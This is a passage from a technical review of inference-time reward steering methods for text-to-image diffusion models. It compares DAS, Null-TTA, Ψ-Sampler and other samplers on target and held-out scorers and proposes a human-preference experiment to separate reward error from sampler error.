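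As a heuristic, MIRA seems to help. When the reward was darkness, DNO produced almost black pictures and lost the white cat in the prompt, whereas MIRA kept the cat. Zhai and colleagues also report that DNO's images moved further from the base model as the number of optimization steps grew, while MIRA's hardly moved. MIRA's average aesthetic score was lower than DNO's, but judges, including people, preferred its images. MIRA is also slow, since each image takes 50 rounds of optimization with 100 denoising steps per round.

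Combining scorers makes the reward itself harder to exploit, but it reduces the gain on each scorer. The combined scorer of Ma and colleagues ranks the candidates by aesthetic score, CLIPScore and ImageReward, then picks the image with the best average rank. It kept 46% of the gain in aesthetic score, 55% of the gain in CLIPScore and 72% of the gain in ImageReward that each scorer achieved when used alone. But it had the best grade from Gemini, which was not part of the combination.

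Averaging ranks also limits the effect of a single extreme score. Suppose one of 96 images scores nine standard deviations above the mean on one scorer and is average on the other two, while another scores two standard deviations above the mean on all three. Averaging standardized scores favours the first image, 3 to 2, but averaging ranks favours the second by a wide margin because it is near the top of every list.

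Kim and colleagues combined standardized scores from ImageReward and CLIPScore. Shifting the weight from one to the other moved the results along a trade-off curve, and some mixtures gave a better balance than either scorer alone. But adding a scorer can make the reward worse for a particular task. On T2I-CompBench, ImageReward alone beat the three-scorer combination in all six categories, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the aesthetic predictor's influence on the combination.

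## Do steered images also do better on held-out rewards and with people?

Steered images usually do better on held-out rewards, although DAS did not keep its advantage in every rerun by another group. It is much less clear whether people prefer them, because few researchers have studied this and most of the evidence is scores from other networks.

### How much does a second scorer add?

Suppose two scorers each match people's choices 70% of the time, which is about PickScore's rate on ordinary images. If their errors are independent, then when both score the same image higher, people will prefer that image 84% of the time. If their errors are identical, the figure stays at 70% because the second scorer adds no information.

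PickScore and HPSv2 both build on CLIP, so they are unlikely to be fully independent. ImageReward builds on BLIP, a different image-text network, but it was also trained on the same kind of human judgements.

A shared error can also hide a fall in quality. Write the steering reward as h + s + e₁ and the held-out reward as h + s + e₂. Here h is true quality, s is the error that both scorers make, and e₁ and e₂ are errors unrelated to each other or to anything else. By the covariance identity, an increase in the tilt strength β changes the averages at these rates:

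mean quality: Var(h) + Cov(h, s)

mean held-out reward: Var(h) + 2 Cov(h, s) + Var(s)

The second rate is the variance of h + s, so it can't be negative. If Var(h) = 1, Var(s) = 4 and Cov(h, s) = −1.5, quality falls at a rate of 0.5 while the held-out reward rises at a rate of 2.

In *HyperAlign*, Xie, Guo and Gong (2026) trained a second network that adjusts the weights of Stable Diffusion v1.5 during denoising, based on the prompt and the partly denoised image. They usually trained it with HPSv2 and a term that keeps the model close to images people preferred. For comparison, they also trained a version on HPSv2 alone.

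| Scorer | Base model | HPSv2 alone | HPSv2 and preferred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 (target) | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.296 |
| ImageReward | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.44 | 5.70 | 5.82 |
| PickScore | 20.66 | 20.43 | 22.01 |
| CLIPScore | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.285 |

The version trained on HPSv2 alone scored below the base model on PickScore and CLIPScore, and Xie and colleagues describe its images as over-optimized and oversaturated. Holding out only ImageReward and the aesthetic score would not have revealed this. The problem showed up in PickScore, which shares CLIP with HPSv2, but not in ImageReward, which doesn't, so a common backbone is a poor guide to which errors two scorers share.

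The averages that Xie and colleagues published for each method also give a rough measure of how the scorers correlate. Across the 11 FLUX rows, HPSv2 has a correlation of 0.97 with the aesthetic score, 0.88 with ImageReward, 0.44 with PickScore and −0.76 with CLIPScore. Across the 13 Stable Diffusion rows, its correlation with CLIPScore is +0.68. These correlations are little evidence about individual images, because they come from a few method averages, several of them for variants of HyperAlign. Still, the change of sign for CLIPScore suggests that agreement between two scorers depends on which images they rate.

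PickScore's agreement with people was measured on test images that had not been selected or altered to get a high PickScore, so its accuracy on steered images could be much lower. Measuring that accuracy would require new human choices on steered images.

### What happened when others ran DAS?

*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* comes closest to repeating the original PickScore experiment. It compares DAS with DNO and with its own method, Null-TTA. At each step, a text-to-image model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and then exaggerates the difference:

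ε̂ = ε_empty + g · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

where g is the guidance scale. Null-TTA adjusts the numerical representation of the empty prompt to raise the predicted score, with penalties for changing that representation or the noise prediction too much. It then draws three candidates for the next noisy image and keeps the best one. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the results were:

| Method | PickScore (target) | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
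|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.23 | 0.34 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 0.290 | 5.08 | 0.40 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.289 | 5.38 | 0.87 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 0.294 | 5.43 | 0.95 |

This result is a good independent confirmation of DAS. Its PickScore is close to the 0.256 that Kim and colleagues measured, and all the held-out rewards rose. DNO had a higher PickScore, but its ImageReward rose only a little and its aesthetic score fell.

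Null-TTA beat DAS on every metric, but its gains beyond PickScore were small. DAS raised PickScore by 0.040 and ImageReward by 0.53 over the base model. Null-TTA raised PickScore by another 0.057 over DAS, but ImageReward by only 0.075. By PickScore's formula, the odds that users would prefer Null-TTA's image to DAS's are about 300 to 1. That's hard to believe when the two methods' HPSv2 and ImageReward scores differ so little.

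Working with text instead of pixels gives only limited protection against reward hacking. In the paper's test with file size as the reward, Null-TTA cut the average JPEG from 81 to 34 kilobytes, but the ImageReward score fell from 0.34 to −0.89.

On SDXL, DAS reached a PickScore of 0.253 and an ImageReward of 1.26, close to the original results. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's scores for unsteered SDXL are the same as those it gives elsewhere for Stable Diffusion v1.5, which looks like a copying error. The paper lists an ImageReward of 0.34 for unsteered SDXL, but Kim and colleagues measured 0.82.

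Xie and colleagues got a very different result when they ran DAS on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with HPSv2 as the target. The target score fell from 0.250 to 0.239, and ImageReward fell from 0.11 to −0.45. DAS also did worse than the base model on the other three scorers and on GenEval (0.34 versus 0.39).

Neither over-optimization nor ordinary under-optimization explains a target score below the base model's. A badly chosen temperature or an error in the setup seems more likely, especially since DAS raised HPSv2 from 0.279 to 0.306 in the Null-TTA experiments. Xie and colleagues don't report the temperature, the tempering schedule or the number of particles. They used 50 denoising steps for all methods, so if they kept the original tempering rate of 0.008, λ would have reached only 0.49, which would have weakened the tilt but wouldn't explain why the images got worse.

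### Harder tasks and better starting points

Placing objects in particular positions is a harder test than making an animal look attractive, because very few of the base model's images meet the request. Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Ψ-Sampler*, argue that SMC wastes particles on such tasks by starting from ordinary noise. Their method spends half its compute on finding better starting noise z, drawn from a distribution proportional to

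N(z; 0, I) · exp(r(x̂₀(z))/α)

where x̂₀(z) is the clean image predicted from pure noise. The method explores this distribution with a Markov chain, a sequence of small random changes. Each proposal mixes the current noise with fresh noise ξ and a push along the reward gradient:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · (ξ + (√η/2) · ∇r(x̂₀(z))/α)

Here η is the step size and ρ = (1 − η/4)/(1 + η/4). The algorithm then accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule that makes the chain converge to the intended distribution. Without the push, mixing old and fresh noise still gives ordinary Gaussian noise, so the chain can take fairly large steps even though FLUX's starting noise has 65,536 numbers.

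Yoon and colleagues compared Ψ-Sampler with DAS and with TDS, which is essentially DAS without tempering. In the layout task, the reward is the overlap between the requested boxes and the boxes where a detector finds the objects. In the counting task, it depends on the difference between the requested number of objects and a counting network's estimate. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) later repeated both comparisons on a faster version of FLUX, with 50 prompts for layout and 60 for counting.

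| Experiment | Measure | TDS | DAS | Ψ-Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, aesthetics | Aesthetic score (target) | 6.85 | 6.94 | 7.01 |
| | ImageReward | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Yoon and colleagues, layout | Overlap (target) | 0.417 | 0.363 | 0.467 |
| | Overlap, second detector | 0.402 | 0.342 | 0.471 |
| | ImageReward | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Yoon and colleagues, counting | Error (target, lower is better) | 1.80 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
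| | ImageReward | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Oh and colleagues, layout | Overlap (target) | 0.352 | 0.297 | 0.348 |
| | ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Oh and colleagues, counting | Error (target, lower is better) | 2.08 | 1.79 | 2.41 |
| | ImageReward | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.05 |

DAS kept a small advantage over TDS on aesthetics. TDS also did well, which is more surprising because Kim and colleagues found that DAS over-optimized on Stable Diffusion v1.5 without tempering. TDS did not over-optimize in this way on FLUX with 20 particles, so the need for tempering may depend on the base model, the temperature or the number of steps.

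On layout, both groups found that DAS under-optimized. It had less overlap than TDS, and in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues the difference also appeared with a second detector. On counting, DAS had a smaller target error than TDS in both studies but a lower ImageReward. Part of the improvement in counting was real, since the average error was also smaller when measured with a second counting network (4.2 objects, compared with 5.3 for TDS). But DAS got the number exactly right for only 15% of the prompts, compared with 27.5% for TDS.

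Ψ-Sampler had the smallest counting error of the three methods in the original study but the largest in the rerun. With so few prompts and different versions of FLUX, small differences between samplers are weak evidence that one is better.

Oh and colleagues think Ψ-Sampler's chain gets stuck in one arrangement of the objects. They run several chains at once, with temperatures such as α, 2α, 4α and 8α. The hotter chains move more freely, and neighbouring chains sometimes exchange their noise. For chains at temperatures T₁α and T₂α, with T₁ < T₂ and predicted rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability of an exchange is

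min(1, exp[(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(r₂ − r₁)/α])

The colder chain always accepts noise with a higher predicted reward, and occasionally accepts noise with a lower one. The particles for SMC come from the coldest chain.

This method, PATHS, had the best average target and held-out scores on both tasks. On the 20 complex layouts, PATHS and the best of four separate chains had nearly the same overlap, the target reward (0.266 and 0.265), but PATHS had a higher ImageReward (1.41 compared with 0.78). Stronger optimization can't explain this difference because the target rewards are nearly equal, though the comparison covers only 20 prompts.

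### Higher reward without better accuracy

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, improve the proposals instead of the starting noise. Their method, TRI-TSMC, first generates four images and gives each denoising run a weight w based on how well it fits the tilted target. It softens the weights to w^τ, with τ between 0 and 1, to keep the new distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the current one. It then trains a small network to make the heavily weighted runs more likely and uses its corrections to generate four more images. A perfect correction would make all the remaining weights equal.

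ImageReward was the target, and the baselines were best-of-n and Feynman-Kac steering.

| Method | SD v1.5: ImageReward | SD v1.5: GenEval | SDXL: ImageReward | SDXL: GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.233 | 0.428 | 0.752 | 0.551 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.750 | 0.599 | 1.094 | 0.732 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.945 | 0.670 | 1.195 | 0.811 |
| Feynman-Kac steering, 8 particles | 0.930 | 0.630 | 1.238 | 0.723 |
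| TRI-TSMC, 4 + 4 images | 0.979 | 0.601 | 1.275 | 0.660 |

Every method improved both measures over the base model, so none over-optimized in the ordinary sense. But among the methods that generated eight images, TRI-TSMC had the highest ImageReward and the lowest GenEval score on both models. Some of that gap might come from returning four final images instead of eight, depending on how the benchmark counted successes. Still, TRI-TSMC raised ImageReward on Stable Diffusion v1.5 by 0.23 over best-of-4 without improving GenEval, so the additional reward apparently didn't come from getting more objects, colours and positions right. HPSv2-style preference scores also hardly differed, at 0.270 for TRI-TSMC and 0.267 for best-of-4.

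TRAILMIX, the method in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026), did better on accuracy with the same target. It pauses after steps 10 and 80 of 100, makes a rough finished copy of each of its four particles in eight steps, and scores the copies with ImageReward. It then resamples with the smallest β that brings the weighted average reward up to 1. If no copy scores above 1, it uses the bell-curve formula to estimate β as the gap between the average reward and 1, divided by the variance of the scores. Prompts the base model already handles well therefore get little or no tilt.

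On SDXL, TRAILMIX raised GenEval from 54.0 to 69.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, about the same as best-of-8's 69.2, while using 42% fewer denoising evaluations. GPT-4o, a general model that accepts images and text, graded how well pictures matched prompts for unusual combinations of objects. The average grade rose from 55.4 to 69.0, compared with 62.7 for best-of-8. The adaptive tilt accounts for little of these gains, since the best fixed β matched it on each benchmark separately. Gourabathina and colleagues didn't run DAS. TRAILMIX returns the highest-scoring of its four images, so its output doesn't follow π even if the particles do.

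In their tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, FreeDoM's results depended on the benchmark. FreeDoM, which here followed gradients from CLIP, raised GPT-4o's grade for unusual single objects from 51.5 to 64.6, slightly above TRAILMIX's 63.6. But its score fell from 45.3 to 38.2 on GenEval, and from 11.5 to 1.6 on a separate test of spatial relations. These results are compatible because the benchmarks use different prompts. FreeDoM can apparently make one odd object more recognizable while getting worse at arranging several.

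### What do accuracy and diversity measures catch?

Because GenEval uses an object detector, it can detect a missing dog in a picture that an aesthetic scorer rates highly. It does not measure visual appeal, and because it checks colours with CLIP, a sampler that exploits CLIP's errors might also improve the colour score. VQAScore, the other accuracy measure in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, uses a model that answers questions about images. On their aesthetic prompts, such as "Tiger", every method scored between 0.95 and 0.97, so VQAScore can show whether the tiger is missing but not whether the picture of it is worse.

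All of these measures rate images individually, so a hundred copies of one excellent fox image would get the same average score as a hundred equally good images of foxes in different scenes. Xie and colleagues show that two fine-tuned versions of FLUX, DanceGRPO and MixGRPO, had higher aesthetic and ImageReward scores than the base model but kept producing a single style, or even the same face, from different starting noise.

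LPIPS and CLIP entropy can detect this because they measure differences between images. Neither distinguishes useful variety from damage, and both can miss the loss of a rare mode. Suppose 1% of the images have a second composition, and the LPIPS distance is 0.7 between compositions and 0.5 within one. Losing the second composition lowers the average distance by only 0.004.

Wang and colleagues did not measure the diversity of their images. In a parallel experiment on text, the share of distinct word pairs was 0.92 for the base model, 0.77 for TRI-TSMC, and 0.83 for Feynman-Kac steering with the same total number of samples. TRI-TSMC may well reduce the diversity of images in a similar way.

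### What have people been asked?

Xie and colleagues ran a human study using FLUX and 100 prompts from the dataset behind HPSv2. They recruited 100 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. For each prompt, participants saw images from several methods and chose the one they preferred overall, the most visually appealing one and the one that best fitted the text. Xie and colleagues report that HyperAlign beat the earlier methods, but they show the percentages only in a chart. They don't say whether they hid the names of the methods or shuffled the images.

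This study provides little evidence about tilted sampling, because HyperAlign trains a network and DAS was not among the methods tested on FLUX. Having only 100 prompts also limits the study. If all 100 people judged every prompt, each question received 10,000 answers, but answers about the same images tend to agree. If the correlation between those answers were 0.3, all 10,000 would carry about as much information as 326 independent answers.

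Two studies of related methods used human judges. In one, the judges preferred MIRA's images to DNO's, and in the other, 36 people compared annealed importance guidance with plain DRaFT. Neither study compared DAS with the base model or a fine-tuned model. The DAS, Null-TTA and TRI-TSMC papers contain no human study, and the main results for Ψ-Sampler, PATHS and TRAILMIX come from automatic measures.

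### A test that could separate the causes

A better experiment would begin with reliable samples from π, which take a manageable amount of compute when the tilt is weak. One can generate many images from the base model, score them and draw from this pool in proportion to exp(βr), much as Aouad and colleagues did with text. If the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve, the effective sample size is the pool size times exp(−b²), where b is the tilt strength β times the rewards' standard deviation. A pool of 10,000 images is equivalent to about 7,800 independent draws at b = 0.5, 3,700 at b = 1 and 180 at b = 2.

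The experiment would run each sampler at the same three temperatures. It would also compare the sampler with π at equal mean reward. That requires a second draw from the pool, with β chosen so that the average reward matches the sampler's. Gourabathina and colleagues prove why this comparison is informative. Let b(x) again be the base distribution, q the sampler's distribution and π_β the tilted target with the same mean reward. Then

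KL(q ‖ b) − KL(π_β ‖ b) = KL(q ‖ π_β)

When a sampler has the same mean reward as the tilted target, its extra KL divergence from the base model equals its KL divergence from the target. For DAS, matching the mean reward is also more practical than matching KL.

Settings with nearly the same target score can differ widely on a held-out reward. In an ablation of Null-TTA with five settings of its penalties, the target score, HPSv2, stayed between 0.337 and 0.346, while ImageReward ranged from 0.30 to 0.79. The lowest ImageReward score was below the base model's 0.33.

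For the human part, each person would see two images for the same prompt in random order, without the names of the methods, and say which they prefer and which fits the prompt better. The sampler's image should be a random draw from its weighted particles, because always showing the highest-scoring particle adds further selection. The answers would point to different causes:

| Comparison | Result | Likely cause |
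|---|---|---|
| Base model and π at b = 0.5 | People prefer the base model | The reward is wrong even for ordinary images |
| π at b = 0.5 and at b = 2 | People prefer b = 0.5 | The temperature is too low for this scorer |
| Sampler and π at equal mean reward | People prefer π | The sampler misses its target |

Comparing the sampler with π at the same temperature would also be useful. If people prefer the sampler's images at the same temperature but not at equal mean reward, those images were better because the sampler optimized the reward less.

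Detecting a preference of 55% to 45% takes about 780 independent choices at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. With five people per pair and a correlation of 0.3 between their answers, the study would need about 1,700 choices on 350 prompts. The pools would contain 3.5 million images. Generating them would take four GPUs about a month at the three seconds per image that Xie and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion v1.5. The same pools could be used for every scorer.

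People should also compare sets of four images, since they can't tell from a single pair whether a method always produces the same composition. A held-out scorer could still cover more prompts and temperatures than people can judge. It should be a different kind of model from the steering reward, such as an object detector when PickScore is the target. Comparing its scores with the human choices would show how far to trust it on steered images.

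The pool is too small for the strongest tilts. A sampler that raises the mean reward by four standard deviations corresponds to b = 4, where one effective draw from π requires about nine million images. At that strength, the experiment could still test whether people like the sampler's images, but not whether an exact sampler would have done better.
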